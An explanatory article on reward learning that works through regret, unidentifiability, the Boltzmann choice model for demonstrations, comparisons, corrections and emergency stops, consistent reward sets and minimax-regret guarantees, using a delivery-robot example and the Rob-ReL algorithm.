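# Worst-case guarantees for inferring a user's preferences from different feedback types

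## Rewards, feedback and regret

Reward learning is the part of machine learning that infers what a person wants from what they do, such as which route a driver takes, which of two options a customer chooses, or when an operator hits the stop button. The result is a reward function, a rule that assigns numbers to outcomes so that a machine can plan for a high total. Engineers use reward learning because such rules are hard to write down. Abbeel and Ng (2004) give the example of highway driving in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. A competent driver trades off speed, following distance, pedestrians and lane changes without much thought, but Abbeel and Ng did not believe they could state the weight of each, even though they could drive.

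The evidence is nearly always consistent with many reward functions, and a machine that plans for the wrong one may serve its user badly. One can still bound the user's loss without knowing which function is right, by calculating the loss under each and taking the largest, or the largest among the reasonably probable ones. This requires exact definitions of the environment, the reward, the loss and the feedback.

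### Behaviour as a vector of features

The usual model of an environment is the Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, and the probability of reaching each next state after a given action in a given state. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on the history. The model also includes a distribution over starting states and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which shrinks later rewards. A policy π gives the probability of each action in every state. Running a policy produces a trajectory ξ, the sequence of states and actions s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁ and so on.

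A feature map φ describes each step by a short list of numbers. For a car these might record whether it has just hit something and whether it is in the middle lane. Adding them up along a trajectory, with discounting, gives the trajectory's feature vector:

Φ(ξ) = φ(s₀, a₀) + γ φ(s₁, a₁) + γ² φ(s₂, a₂) + …

The reward weights w measure how much the user values each feature, and the reward of a trajectory ξ is the weighted sum w·Φ(ξ). Since the sum is linear, the expected reward of a policy π depends only on its average feature vector, Φ(π), which Abbeel and Ng write as μ(π) and call its feature expectations. Two policies with the same average feature vector therefore have the same expected reward for every possible user. If a machine chooses randomly once at the start, following π₁ with probability λ and π₂ otherwise, its average feature vector is λΦ(π₁) + (1 − λ)Φ(π₂).

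Linear rewards can still be complicated functions of the state, because each feature can be nonlinear. The choice of features limits which rewards can be expressed. If no weighted sum of the features matches the user's true reward, Abbeel and Ng's performance guarantee weakens in proportion to the largest discrepancy at any state. That is tolerable when a weighted sum roughly approximates the true reward, but much less so when an important feature is missing.

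For example, suppose a delivery robot can choose among three behaviours, described by two features, speed and careful handling. The user's weights on these features are w = (cos θ, sin θ) for some angle θ between 0° and 90°. At 0° the user cares only about speed, and at 90° only about careful handling. The true angle, which the robot is not given, is 30°, so w = (0.866, 0.5).

| Behaviour | Feature vector (speed, care) | Value w·Φ at θ = 30° |
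|---|---|---|
| A: fast and rough | (1, 0) | 0.866 |
| B: slow and gentle | (0, 1) | 0.500 |
| C: a compromise | (0.7, 0.7) | 0.956 |

C is best, and A is nearly as good. Tossing a fair coin between A and B is worse than choosing C, because it yields (0.5, 0.5) on average and a value of 0.683.

### Regret

The regret of a policy is what the user loses, under the true reward, by getting that policy and not the best one available:

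regret(π, w) = max over π′ of w·Φ(π′) − w·Φ(π)

In *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Niekum (2017) use the names "policy loss" and "expected value difference" for the same quantity. In the robot example, C has a regret of 0, A has 0.090 and B has 0.456.

Unlike minimum value, regret counts against a policy only where another policy would have done better under the same reward. Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, point out that a policy can have a low value under a candidate reward for which every other policy does badly too. Guaranteeing a minimum value means planning against that candidate, which makes the machine's behavior too cautious for no gain.

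### Why behaviour never fixes the weights

The robot cannot compute its own regret, because the formula contains w, which it does not know. It also cannot recover w exactly, however long it watches the user, because a large set of reward functions makes the observed policy optimal. Ng and Russell (2000) called this problem degeneracy in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*.

*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) separates three reasons why a user's behaviour may not identify their reward. One is the trivial reward, which gives every state the same number, such as zero. All behaviour is optimal under this reward, so no observed behaviour can rule it out. An algorithm guaranteed to recognise users with no preferences would have to misjudge some users who have them, because both kinds of user can act identically.

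Scale is another cause, because multiplying a reward by a positive constant, or adding the same constant to every state's reward, doesn't change any decision. Amin and Singh compare this to counting in dollars or cents. The rewards (1, 2, 3, 4) and (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1) over four states describe the same preferences in different units. They regard both the trivial reward and the choice of units as matters of representation, which no experiment can settle.

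Their remaining, more substantive cause is that rewards expressing different preferences can have the same best policy in a given environment. In the robot example, C beats A whenever tan θ exceeds 3/7 and beats B whenever tan θ is below 7/3, so C is the best behaviour for every θ between about 23.2° and 66.8°. Watching a user who always chooses optimally therefore can't distinguish 30° from 60°, however many times they choose C. A different environment might, which is why Amin and Singh let the learner pick new ones.

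*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) catalogues further changes to a reward that cannot be detected even with infinite data. Potential shaping, for example, adds γh(s′) − h(s) to the reward for each step from s to s′, where h is any function of the state. Over an endless trajectory, the discounted additions sum to −h(s₀). The total discounted reward of every trajectory from the same starting state therefore shifts by the same amount, so demonstrations stay the same.

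Skalse and colleagues also explain that the ambiguity does no harm when all the rewards that fit the data lead to the same result in the intended use. If the robot only has to pick among A, B and C, for example, mistaking 30° for 60° does no harm. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, object that this condition is hard to check and gives only a yes-or-no answer. At θ = 20° the best behaviour is A, so the candidates 20° and 30° don't meet the condition. But a user at 20° who got C would lose only 0.042, which may be acceptable. They therefore measure how much can be lost because of the ambiguity.

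### Fixing the scale

Regret has no finite upper bound unless the size of w is fixed or limited, as Brown and Niekum show. Multiplying w by 100 leaves the user's best policy unchanged but raises the regret of B from 0.456 to 45.6. A large enough multiplier takes the regret of any suboptimal policy past any bound.

Authors normalise w in different ways. Brown and Niekum require the absolute values of the weights to sum to 1, and Abbeel and Ng require them to sum to at most 1. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, limit the Euclidean length of w to 1, and Lazzati and Metelli keep the reward of every step between 0 and 1. Requiring "at most 1" rather than exactly 1 allows the all-zero reward, but this does not affect a worst-case bound, because regret grows in proportion to the length of w and so is always largest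 at the maximum length allowed.

The choice of norm affects the size of the regret. The weights (cos θ, sin θ) have Euclidean length 1 at every angle. If they are rescaled to sum to 1, the true weights become (0.634, 0.366) and the regret of B drops from 0.456 to 0.334. The conversion factor varies with θ, from 1 at 0° to 1.41 at 45°, so changing the norm can change which candidate user is the worst case. Bounds from papers with different normalisations are therefore not directly comparable. The norm is a modelling choice that deserves some thought, because it sets how much is at stake for one possible user relative to another.

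### Feedback as a choice

Evidence about w comes in forms that do not look much alike. A demonstration is a whole trajectory, while an emergency stop is a single press of a button. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, proposed a common model, in which every piece of feedback is a choice that the user made from some set of options, whether or not anybody laid the options out. The model has two ingredients. The choice set contains the options, and a grounding function ψ maps each option to a trajectory (or to a distribution over trajectories). The grounding is necessary because only trajectories have rewards; a spoken instruction or a button press has none of its own. The probability that a user with weights w picks option c is

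P(c | w) = exp(β w·Φ(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β w·Φ(ψ(c′)))

where the sum runs over every option c′ in the choice set. The rationality parameter β sets how reliably the user picks the better option. At β = 0 the user picks at random, and as β goes to infinity the user stops making mistakes.

The common kinds of feedback fit as follows.

- A demonstration is a choice from all the trajectories the user could have shown, and ψ leaves the chosen one as it is.
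- A comparison is a choice between the two trajectories on display.
- A correction, such as a push on a robot arm, is a choice from all possible pushes, and ψ turns each push into a smoothly bent version of the robot's original trajectory. (Larian and colleagues use a simpler version, a choice between the original trajectory and the corrected one.)
- An emergency stop is a choice between "off", which ψ maps to the trajectory so far followed by standing still, and doing nothing, which it maps to the trajectory the robot was about to complete.
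- A proxy reward, meaning a reward function that a designer wrote with certain training environments in mind, is a choice from all those the designer might have written, and ψ maps each to the behaviour it produces in those environments.

Comparisons are the only feedback type in which the user sees the choice set. For the others, the modeller has to guess it, and Jeon and colleagues acknowledge the risk. If a driver demonstrates at 50 km/h because the car can't go faster, but the modeller's choice set includes faster trajectories, the demonstration will count as evidence that the driver prefers 50 km/h.

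The exponential form has some justification. Jeon and colleagues derive it by considering a user who settles for options that fall short of the best by ε on average. Of all the choice patterns with this average shortfall, the exponential one has the highest entropy, meaning that it assumes the least beyond the shortfall itself. A larger ε corresponds to a smaller β. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) gives an argument from axioms, the main one being that the relative odds of choosing two options should not depend on which others are available. This axiom helps to single out the exponential form only when there are three or more options, whereas the most common feedback for language models compares two. The exponential form is still the default. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) describes it as the standard model of human decisions, though it proposes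 letting β vary from one comparison to the next.

With β = 10, the robot's user chooses C over A in 71% of comparisons and C over B in 99%. The user often makes mistakes when the options are nearly equal in reward, but rarely when a mistake would lose a lot of reward.

The formula contains β and w only as a product, so the problem of units arises here too. A user with β = 10 and weights of length 1 chooses exactly like a user with β = 1 and weights of length 10. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* concludes that claims about the right value of β are meaningless until someone fixes the scale of the reward. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that, in practice, estimating β requires a calibration reward. Normalising w removes this ambiguity along with the other one. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) shows this for weights that are non-negative and sum to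 1, provided that the differences between the options the user compares span feature space.

The robot example meets that condition. The logarithm of the odds is β × 0.090 for C over A and β × 0.456 for C over B. Their ratio, about 5.1, does not depend on β and determines θ. So a user who errs in exactly this way eventually reveals more than a perfect one, who would make the same choices among the three behaviours at 30° and at 60°. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that noise of this exponential form carries information about how strongly the user prefers one option, while noiseless comparisons show only the order. They add that the result depends heavily on the exact form of the noise and on unlimited data, neither of which real users provide.

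### Three promises about regret

Each piece of feedback makes some weights more probable than others when β is moderate, and acts as a constraint that rules out some weights when β is very large. The guarantees about regret differ between the two cases.

The strictest guarantee covers all reward weights that fit the feedback, known as the consistent set. The true weights are in this set, so a policy's true regret cannot exceed its worst-case regret, which is its largest regret under any weights in the set. Lazzati and Metelli build on this argument, which requires no assumption about which weights are likely. It does require error-free feedback, since one mistaken comparison can exclude the true weights from the set. Regan and Boutilier look for the policy with the smallest worst-case regret, called the minimax regret. If the minimax regret is δ, no other policy can beat the chosen one by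 more than δ, whichever weights in the set are the user's.

A weaker guarantee covers most of the posterior, the probability distribution over reward weights given the feedback. The 95% value at risk is the level that regret stays at or below with 95% posterior probability. Brown and Niekum give the example of a hospital robot that has learned from demonstrations to lift patients out of bed and asks for more demonstrations until this level is low enough. The bound may not hold for rewards that are possible but very improbable, and it depends on the prior and on β.

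The third kind of guarantee concerns average regret over the posterior. With linear rewards, this average is easy to minimise, because the policy that minimises it is the best policy for the posterior mean of the reward weights w.

Worst-case regret, average regret and value at risk can differ widely for the same policy. For example, a policy might have no regret under 97% of the posterior and a regret of 100 under the other 3%. Its worst-case regret is 100, its average regret is 3, and its value at risk at 95% is zero. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, criticise value at risk because it can leave out rare disasters like this. They prefer the conditional value at risk, the average over the worst 5% of cases, which is 60 here.

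They do not recommend planning purely for the worst case either. A robot that avoids every unfamiliar patch of red floor because it might be lava is safe but not very useful, and a car that plans only for improbable disasters may never merge onto a busy highway. Their method lets the designer choose how to balance average performance against performance in the worst cases. They would put the weight on the worst cases for a car that meets an unknown object on the road, but would worry much less about them for a vacuum cleaner that meets an unknown floor pattern.

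## Noiseless feedback and the set of consistent rewards

A guarantee that covers every reward that fits the feedback needs an exact description of the consistent set. The choice model yields one when the rationality parameter β goes to infinity. For a user with weights w, the odds of choosing option c over option c′ are

exp(β w·[Φ(ψ(c)) − Φ(ψ(c′))])

If c has a lower reward than c′ under w, the exponent is negative and the odds shrink to zero as β grows. A user of the delivery robot at θ = 20°, for example, values behaviour A 0.042 more highly than C. Such a user would choose C over A 40% of the time at β = 10, 1.4% of the time at β = 100, and practically never at β = 1000. So when an error-free user chooses C over A, their angle cannot be 20°. In general, as Jeon and colleagues note, an error-free user's choice of c means that

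w·[Φ(ψ(c)) − Φ(ψ(c′))] ≥ 0 for every option c′ in the choice set.

The sign is ≥ and not > because a user who likes two options equally may pick either.

### What each type of feedback rules out

A comparison gives a single inequality, w·[Φ(ξ⁺) − Φ(ξ⁻)] ≥ 0, where ξ⁺ is the chosen trajectory and ξ⁻ the rejected one. The weights that satisfy it form a half-space whose boundary passes through the origin. Features that the two trajectories share cancel out. Jeon and colleagues illustrate this with a robot whose weights concern staying off a rug, keeping the rug clean and reaching a nearby goal. A user who prefers a path around the rug to one across it rules out weights that favour going on the rug, but reveals nothing about the goal, because both paths end there. For the delivery robot, choosing A over B means cos θ ≥ sin θ, which leaves θ between 0° and 45°.

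A demonstration gives one such inequality for every alternative the user could have shown. On the rug grid, some alternatives never reach the goal, so a demonstration also rules out weights that make the goal bad. When the delivery robot's user demonstrates C, the result is two inequalities, C over A and C over B, which leave exactly the angles at which C is best, about 23.2° to 66.8°.

For corrections, the modeller has to decide what the user's alternatives were. If the user could have pushed a robot arm in any way, the actual push must lead to at least as much reward as every other push, and as no push at all. Larian and colleagues more cautiously require only that the corrected trajectory be at least as good as the robot's own. If the user corrects the delivery robot from A to C, the cautious version leaves angles from 23.2° to 90°. Assuming that the user could also have chosen B lowers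 the upper limit to 66.8°, but this is only justified if the user had that option.

An emergency stop at time t is a comparison of halting with continuing. Everything before the stop is common to both trajectories and cancels. In Larian and colleagues' formulation, the halted robot repeats its current step forever, so the difference vector is

γᵗ⁺¹/(1 − γ) φ(sₜ, aₜ) − [γᵗ⁺¹ φ(sₜ₊₁, aₜ₊₁) + γᵗ⁺² φ(sₜ₊₂, aₜ₊₂) + …]

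Suppose a user stops a robot on bare floor, where every feature is zero, just before it would have crossed one lava cell and then finished at its goal. With γ = 0.9, dividing the inequality by γᵗ gives 0 ≥ 0.9 w(lava) + 0.81 w(goal), so the harm of the lava must be at least 90% of the benefit of reaching the goal. The stop limits the total value of the remaining steps but does not identify which of them the user objected to. If the user watches and lets the robot continue, the inequality is reversed, because under the model, doing nothing is also a choice.

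A proxy reward constrains the true reward only through the behaviour it produces in the training environments. The assumption is that no other proxy would have produced behaviour the designer liked better there. If a designer gives the delivery robot a proxy with θ = 60°, the robot does C, just as it would with a proxy at 45°. Either proxy leaves angles from 23.2° to 66.8° consistent, provided that the designer could also have written proxies that lead to A and B. This range includes the true angle of 30°, even though neither proxy matches it.

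Other kinds of feedback correspond to averages over trajectories or to trajectories that nobody sees. Jeon and colleagues map the instruction "avoid the rug" to all paths that avoid it, in equal proportions. The average reward of these paths must be at least as high as the average for any other instruction the user might have given. Since rewards are linear in the features, this is still a linear inequality, with average feature vectors in place of those of single trajectories. Praise for a trajectory means it was at least as good as the trajectory the user expected, which the modeller has to guess.

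### The behavioural equivalence class

Listing every alternative to a demonstration is infeasible in all but tiny environments, since four actions and 20 steps already give about a trillion action sequences. A result attributed to Ng and Russell in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Niekum, 2018) avoids this problem by checking one action at a time.

They define the behavioural equivalence class of a policy π as the set of all reward weights under which π is optimal. Let μ(s, a) be the expected discounted feature vector from taking action a in state s and following π from then on. The value of doing so is w·μ(s, a). If π is optimal, a single deviation cannot improve on it, so

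w·[μ(s, π(s)) − μ(s, b)] ≥ 0 for every state s and every action b.

Conversely, if no single deviation increases the value, then no series of deviations does, because one can undo them from last to first without lowering the value. For a policy with one action per state, one inequality for each state and each alternative action is therefore enough to establish that the policy is optimal.

Brown and Niekum's example is a grid with two rows and three columns. The episode ends in the top-left cell. The top-middle cell is grey and all the others are white, with weights w₁ for grey and w₀ for white. The policy heads for the top-left cell but avoids the grey one, so from the top-right corner it takes the long way round. That route visits five white cells, whereas the direct one visits a white cell, the grey cell and another white cell. The long way is at least as good if

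w₀(1 + γ + γ² + γ³ + γ⁴) ≥ w₀ + γw₁ + γ²w₀

which simplifies to (1 + γ² + γ³)w₀ ≥ w₁, or 2.539w₀ ≥ w₁ at γ = 0.9. The weight w₀ must also be zero or negative, since otherwise the robot would do better to stay on the white cells and keep collecting reward. So a grey cell must be at least 2.539 times as costly as a white one. With four actions in each of six cells there are 18 inequalities, but these two imply the rest.

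A demonstration from this policy contributes only the inequalities for the states it visits. One demonstration in the paper starts at a less revealing cell and establishes only that w₁ ≤ w₀ ≤ 0. This leaves a 45° range of directions for the weights, compared with 21.5° for the whole policy. Grey and white could still carry the same penalty. A demonstration starting in the top-right corner would have given the same set as the whole policy.

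Computing μ(s, b) requires knowing what π does after an action the user never took. Brown and Niekum can assume this knowledge because they choose demonstrations on behalf of a teacher who knows the whole policy. A learner who sees only the demonstration doesn't have this knowledge and must instead check, for each candidate w, that the demonstrated trajectory is at least as good as the best alternative.

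Larian and colleagues extend the idea to mixed feedback, which may come from several environments that share the same features. Their generalised behavioural equivalence class contains every w with w·ΔΦ ≥ 0 for every difference vector ΔΦ from the demonstrations, comparisons, corrections and stops. If the feedback consists of demonstrations of an optimal policy that together visit every state, this class is the behavioural equivalence class of that policy.

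### Intersections, cones and redundant constraints

To combine pieces of feedback, one takes the intersection of their sets. The delivery robot's user might leave any of these ranges:

| Feedback | Constraint | Range of θ | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | tan θ ≤ 1 | 0° to 45° | 45° |
| C over A, or a correction from A to C | tan θ ≥ 3/7 | 23.2° to 90° | 66.8° |
| C over B | tan θ ≤ 7/3 | 0° to 66.8° | 66.8° |
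| Demonstration of C | 3/7 ≤ tan θ ≤ 7/3 | 23.2° to 66.8° | 43.6° |
| Demonstration of C, and A over B | 3/7 ≤ tan θ ≤ 1 | 23.2° to 45° | 21.8° |

The single comparison "A over B" and the demonstration of C leave ranges of nearly equal width, but only the demonstration identifies the best behaviour.

Jeon and colleagues combine three types of feedback for a robot arm that has to trade off efficiency against its distance from a person and from a table. They represent the possible weights by 1,371 points on part of a sphere. A proxy with equal weights produced the right trajectories in two training environments, but many other weights were also consistent with it, and some of them led to bad trajectories in two test environments. After the user improved one trajectory and compared two others, all the remaining weights produced trajectories with the right features in all four environments.

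Because every boundary passes through the origin, any positive multiple of a consistent w is consistent too, and so is the sum of two consistent vectors. The consistent set is therefore a convex cone with flat sides, which is a wedge in two dimensions and an endless pyramid in three. Normalising the weights cuts it down to a finite size. Further error-free answers can shrink the cone but never remove the true weights. (Contradictory answers, which only a user who makes mistakes can give, may leave nothing but the zero vector.)

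The cone includes the zero vector, which fits any behaviour. On Brown and Niekum's grid, the weights w₀ = 0 and w₁ = −1 also fit, but a robot that planned with them might wander around the white cells forever. In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020) want to test whether a robot's own weights will make it behave well for its user, so they exclude these cases by requiring each of the user's best actions to be strictly better than every other action. A worst-case bound doesn't need this requirement because regret varies continuously with w. Weights on the edge of the cone can't give much more regret than those just inside it.

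Ties can flatten the cone. If an error-free user demonstrates two different actions in the same state, both must be optimal, and the two opposite inequalities combine into an equation. A user who sometimes chooses A over B and sometimes B over A must have weights at exactly 45°. With more than two features, such an equation can leave a large set of possible weights that has zero volume. Brown and Niekum show that an earlier method by Cakmak and Lopes, which selects demonstrations by how much volume they remove, can therefore estimate zero uncertainty and stop before any demonstration has shown the learner how two kinds of cell compare.

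Many constraints are redundant, meaning that the others already imply them. One can detect this with a linear program, which minimises a weighted sum subject to linear inequalities. To test a constraint w·ΔΦ ≥ 0, one leaves it out and minimises w·ΔΦ subject to the rest. If the minimum is zero or more, the constraint is redundant. If it is negative, the constraint excludes some weights that the others allow. The weights need limits, such as 0 to 1, because the cone of allowed weights is unbounded.

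Suppose the delivery robot's user has chosen both A over B and C over B. We test whether "C over B" is redundant by minimising 0.7w(speed) − 0.3w(care) subject to w(speed) ≥ w(care). The minimum is 0, so it is redundant. We test "A over B" by minimising w(speed) − w(care) subject to 0.7w(speed) ≥ 0.3w(care). The minimum is −4/7, at w = (3/7, 1), so "A over B" has to stay. Brown and Niekum first rescale the difference vectors and delete duplicates. They then go through the list once, deleting each redundant constraint as soon as they find it, because two constraints can each be redundant given the other, and deleting both would enlarge the set of consistent rewards.

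Filtering can greatly reduce the number of questions in a test. In a driving simulator, Brown and colleagues asked a simulated user 100 comparison questions, then discarded redundant ones and those where the two options seemed nearly equal. One of the resulting tests had only six questions but correctly classified every set of robot weights in the evaluation.

### Known probabilities and imperfect demonstrators

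Lazzati and Metelli define feedback more broadly, as any statement that places the true reward in some set. This includes a statement that one step is worth 80% of a whole trajectory. For linear rewards, the main sets they list are as follows.

| What is known | Consistent set |
|---|---|
| The demonstrator's policy π is optimal | w·Φ(π) = max over π′ of w·Φ(π′) |
| π falls short of the optimum by at most t | max over π′ of w·Φ(π′) − w·Φ(π) ≤ t |
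| π maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness (maximum causal entropy) | all w for which π is that maximum |
| The user prefers ξ₁ to ξ₂ | w·[Φ(ξ₁) − Φ(ξ₂)] ≥ 0 |
| The user chooses ξ₁ over ξ₂ with probability q | β w·[Φ(ξ₁) − Φ(ξ₂)] = log(q/(1 − q)) |
| The user prefers policy π₁ to π₂, or chooses it with probability q | as for trajectories, with Φ(π₁) and Φ(π₂) |

The paper adds comparisons of policies as a type of feedback. For example, a user might watch many recordings of two drivers and say which one drives better, without driving themselves or judging any single journey.

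The allowance t is useful when a demonstrator is slightly careless. Suppose the delivery robot's user, whose true angle is 30°, demonstrates A, which is 0.090 worse than C. Treating this demonstration as optimal leaves angles from 0° to 23.2°, which excludes the true angle. Allowing a shortfall of up to t = 0.1 leaves 0° to 30.7°, which includes it. The allowance makes the set larger and makes it depend on the scale of w, since t is an amount of reward. The set remains convex because t only shifts the boundary of each linear inequality.

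*Reward Compatibility* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2025) also considers a demonstrator who is known to fall short by at least some amount. The set of consistent rewards can then split in two. If the user demonstrates C and falls short by between 0.05 and 0.1, then θ lies either between 15.7° and 19.4° or between 70.6° and 74.3°. The user should have shown A if θ is in the lower range and B if it is in the upper range.

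To compute any of these sets exactly, the modeller must know how the environment works and what the demonstrator would do in it. Usually the modeller has to estimate both from samples. Lazzati and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, the whole consistent set cannot be estimated efficiently when the state space is large or continuous, even if the rewards and transition probabilities are both linear in known features. They propose computing the demonstrator's shortfall under individual candidate rewards instead, which is feasible in these linear environments.

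If the probability of each choice is known, it determines the set of consistent rewards exactly, even though the user makes mistakes. With β = 10, the delivery robot's user chooses C over A 71% of the time. Setting 10(−0.3 cos θ + 0.7 sin θ) equal to log(0.71/0.29) gives θ = 30°, to the nearest degree. If the user never made mistakes, a preference for C over A would only narrow θ to between 23.2° and 90°. But a single answer from the noisy user rules out no rewards, because at any finite β both options have nonzero probability under every w.

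In practice, learning the probability requires asking the same question many times. If the user chose C in 71 of 100 independent answers, a 95% confidence interval for q would run from about 62% to 80%, which corresponds to angles between about 27° and 34°. This range is narrow, but it depends on β being exactly 10 and, unlike a set inferred from error-free answers, it can miss the true angle.

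## From a consistent set to a bound on regret

If the feedback is error-free, the consistent set contains the true weights, so a policy's true regret is at most its worst-case regret over the set. A designer can calculate this bound without knowing the true weights. Lazzati and Metelli, like Regan and Boutilier, choose the policy that minimizes it.

### The minimax choice

Before the delivery robot gets any feedback, θ could be anything from 0° to 90°. Behaviour A is worth nothing to a user at 90°, who would get 1 from B, so A's worst-case regret is 1. B's worst-case regret is also 1, for a user at 0°. C is worth 0.7 to both of these users, and its regret is never more than 0.30. C is therefore the minimax choice, and the minimax regret is 0.30.

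Suppose the user then chooses A over B, which leaves angles from 0° to 45°. C can still lose 0.30, if the user cares only about speed. A now loses the most at 45°, where A is worth 0.707 and C is worth 0.990. That loss is 0.283, so A narrowly becomes the minimax choice. A demonstration of C helps far more, because it leaves only angles at which C is best and so reduces the minimax regret to zero.

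The true angle is 30°, where C is best and A has a regret of 0.090. The answer "A over B" therefore improves the robot's guarantee but makes its behaviour worse. Error-free feedback can never raise the minimax regret, because the maximum over a smaller set is never larger. It can raise the actual regret, but not above the guarantee.

Randomising can lower the minimax regret. If the robot does A with probability p and C otherwise, its average regret is 0.3(1 − p) at 0° and 0.283p at 45°. The two are equal at p = 0.515, where both are 0.146, about half the minimax regret without randomising. (Before any feedback, randomising does not help, because no mixture of the three behaviours gives more than 0.7 of both speed and care.) The 0.146 is an average over the robot's random draws, and on any one delivery the user could still lose 0.283 or 0.30. The average is a fair measure if the robot draws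 afresh for each of many deliveries, but less so for a decision made once.

The proportions of the mixture matter too. Lazzati and Metelli give an example with two candidate rewards. Action a₁ is worth 1 and a₂ is worth 0 under the first, while a₁ is worth 1 − Δ and a₂ is worth 1 under the second. Always playing a₁ loses at most Δ. They mistakenly recommend an even mixture of the two actions as better still, though it loses 0.5 under the first reward. The minimax mixture plays a₂ with probability Δ/(1 + Δ) and loses Δ/(1 + Δ) under either reward. For Δ = 0.1, that loss is 0.091, only slightly better than the maximum loss of 0.1 from always playing a₁.

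Researchers in reward learning adopted minimax regret from preference elicitation, the study of how to question people about what they value. In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) credit Craig Boutilier and co-authors with using it in the 2000s to make decisions, including in auctions, when they knew only part of a person's utility function. Regan and Boutilier later applied it to Markov decision processes with unknown rewards.

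Lazzati and Metelli point out that some methods of imitating a demonstrator fit the same pattern. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm looks for a policy π that minimises the largest value of w·[Φ(demonstrator) − Φ(π)] over all allowed weights w. If the two average feature vectors match, this value is zero for every w. This guarantees that π is as good as the demonstrator's policy, even if the demonstrator is far from optimal, but not that it is any better.

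### Uninformativeness

Planning is not the only use for a learned reward. Lazzati and Metelli describe a use by a set of possible outputs x and a loss L(w, x), which is how bad the output x would be if w were the true weights. They define the uninformativeness of some feedback for that use as

min over x of [max of L(w, x) over all w in the consistent set]

If x is a policy and L is its regret, this is the minimax regret. x could also be a number, such as an estimate of how much more the user values C than A, and L the size of the error. After the demonstration of C, this gap could be anything from 0 (at 23.2°) to 0.525 (at 66.8°). The best estimate is the midpoint, 0.263, which is wrong by at most 0.263. After the comparison "A over B", the gap lies between −0.30 and 0.283, and the best estimate is wrong by at most 0.291. So the demonstration shows which of the three behaviours to choose,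 but it is hardly better than the comparison for estimating the gap between C and A.

If the uninformativeness is too high for the intended use, the designer can collect more feedback or accept a weaker guarantee. The designer can also assume more, for example that a demonstrator is optimal rather than nearly optimal. This shrinks both the consistent set and the calculated loss. But the guarantee then depends on the new assumption, and Lazzati and Metelli warn that the error is unknown if the assumption is false.

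### Why an arbitrary consistent reward is not enough

According to Lazzati and Metelli, most reward-learning methods pick a reward that fits the feedback and plan as if it were the true one. The resulting policy may do badly under other rewards that also fit, and these methods do not estimate how badly it might do.

Suppose the delivery robot has seen the demonstration of C and picks θ = 23.2°, at the edge of the consistent set. A and C are tied at this angle, so the robot may do A. If the user's true angle is 66.8°, doing A loses 0.525, whereas copying the demonstration loses nothing. The all-zero reward, which also fits the demonstration, is worse because a planner that uses it may follow any policy. Lazzati and Metelli show that in a task of H steps, with rewards between 0 and 1, a planner that picks this reward can lose as much as H even though the uninformativeness is zero.

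How much a robust choice can reduce the worst-case error depends on the loss. Suppose the output is itself a reward and the loss is a true distance, meaning that it is symmetric and satisfies the triangle inequality. The robust output is then the Chebyshev centre of the consistent set, which is the centre of the smallest ball containing the set, and the uninformativeness is the ball's radius. An arbitrary reward from the set can be wrong by the set's full diameter. The radius is at least half the diameter, so the robust choice can at best halve the worst-case error. For Euclidean distance, the radius is also less than 71% of the diameter, so the robust choice reduces the worst-case error by at least 29%. The loss from planning with the wrong reward is not a true distance, and the all-zero reward shows that a robust choice can then eliminate the worst-case error.

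The Chebyshev centre can lie outside the consistent set. Lazzati and Metelli give an example with three actions and two candidate rewards, (1, 0, 0.5) and (0, 1, 0.5). A planner that uses either candidate loses 1 if the other is true, whereas the third action never loses more than 0.5. To make a planner choose the third action, the designer must supply a reward under which it is strictly the best. Neither candidate does this, nor does any average of the two, because one of the first two actions is always worth at least 0.5. The safest reward to plan with is therefore inconsistent with the feedback. Lazzati and Metelli believe that no one working on reward learning had previously looked for a reward outside the set.

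### Estimating the strength of a preference

No single algorithm computes the robust output for every use. Lazzati and Metelli's algorithm, Rob-ReL, estimates how much more the user values policy π₁ than policy π₂. It accepts comparisons of trajectories and of policies, as well as demonstrations by people who fall short of the optimum by at most a known amount t. The reward can take any value between 0 and 1 for each state, action and time step.

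Rob-ReL finds the largest and smallest values, M and m, that the difference between the two policies can take across the consistent set. It outputs the midpoint (M + m)/2 as its estimate and (M − m)/2 as the uninformativeness. Finding M and m is a convex problem because the difference is linear in the reward and the set is convex. The algorithm attaches a penalty to each constraint, then alternates between making small adjustments to the reward and to the penalties.

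With real data, Rob-ReL must estimate how often each policy visits each state, which it does by counting visits in recorded trajectories. It must also explore every environment in which someone gave a demonstration, to find out how well that person could have done. Let S be the number of states, A the number of actions and H the number of steps. With probability at least 1 − δ, the estimate is wrong by at most the uninformativeness plus ε, and the reported uninformativeness is itself accurate to within ε. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, this takes at most

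S A H⁵ log(1/δ) / (ε² ξ²)

recorded trajectories from each policy. For exploring each demonstration environment, the factor log(1/δ) becomes S + log(1/δ). The number of iterations also grows as 1/ε², and roughly in proportion to the number of pieces of feedback.

The proof assumes that at least one reward satisfies every constraint with a safety margin of ξ. This excludes demonstrators whom the modeller treats as optimal, because no policy can do better than the optimal one under any reward. The allowance t must be at least ξ.

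These bounds are polynomial, but they can be large even for small problems. Lazzati and Metelli's experiment uses a toy road with 12 states, 3 actions and 5 steps, for which S A H⁵ is 112,500. Setting both ε and ξ to 0.1 multiplies this by 10,000.

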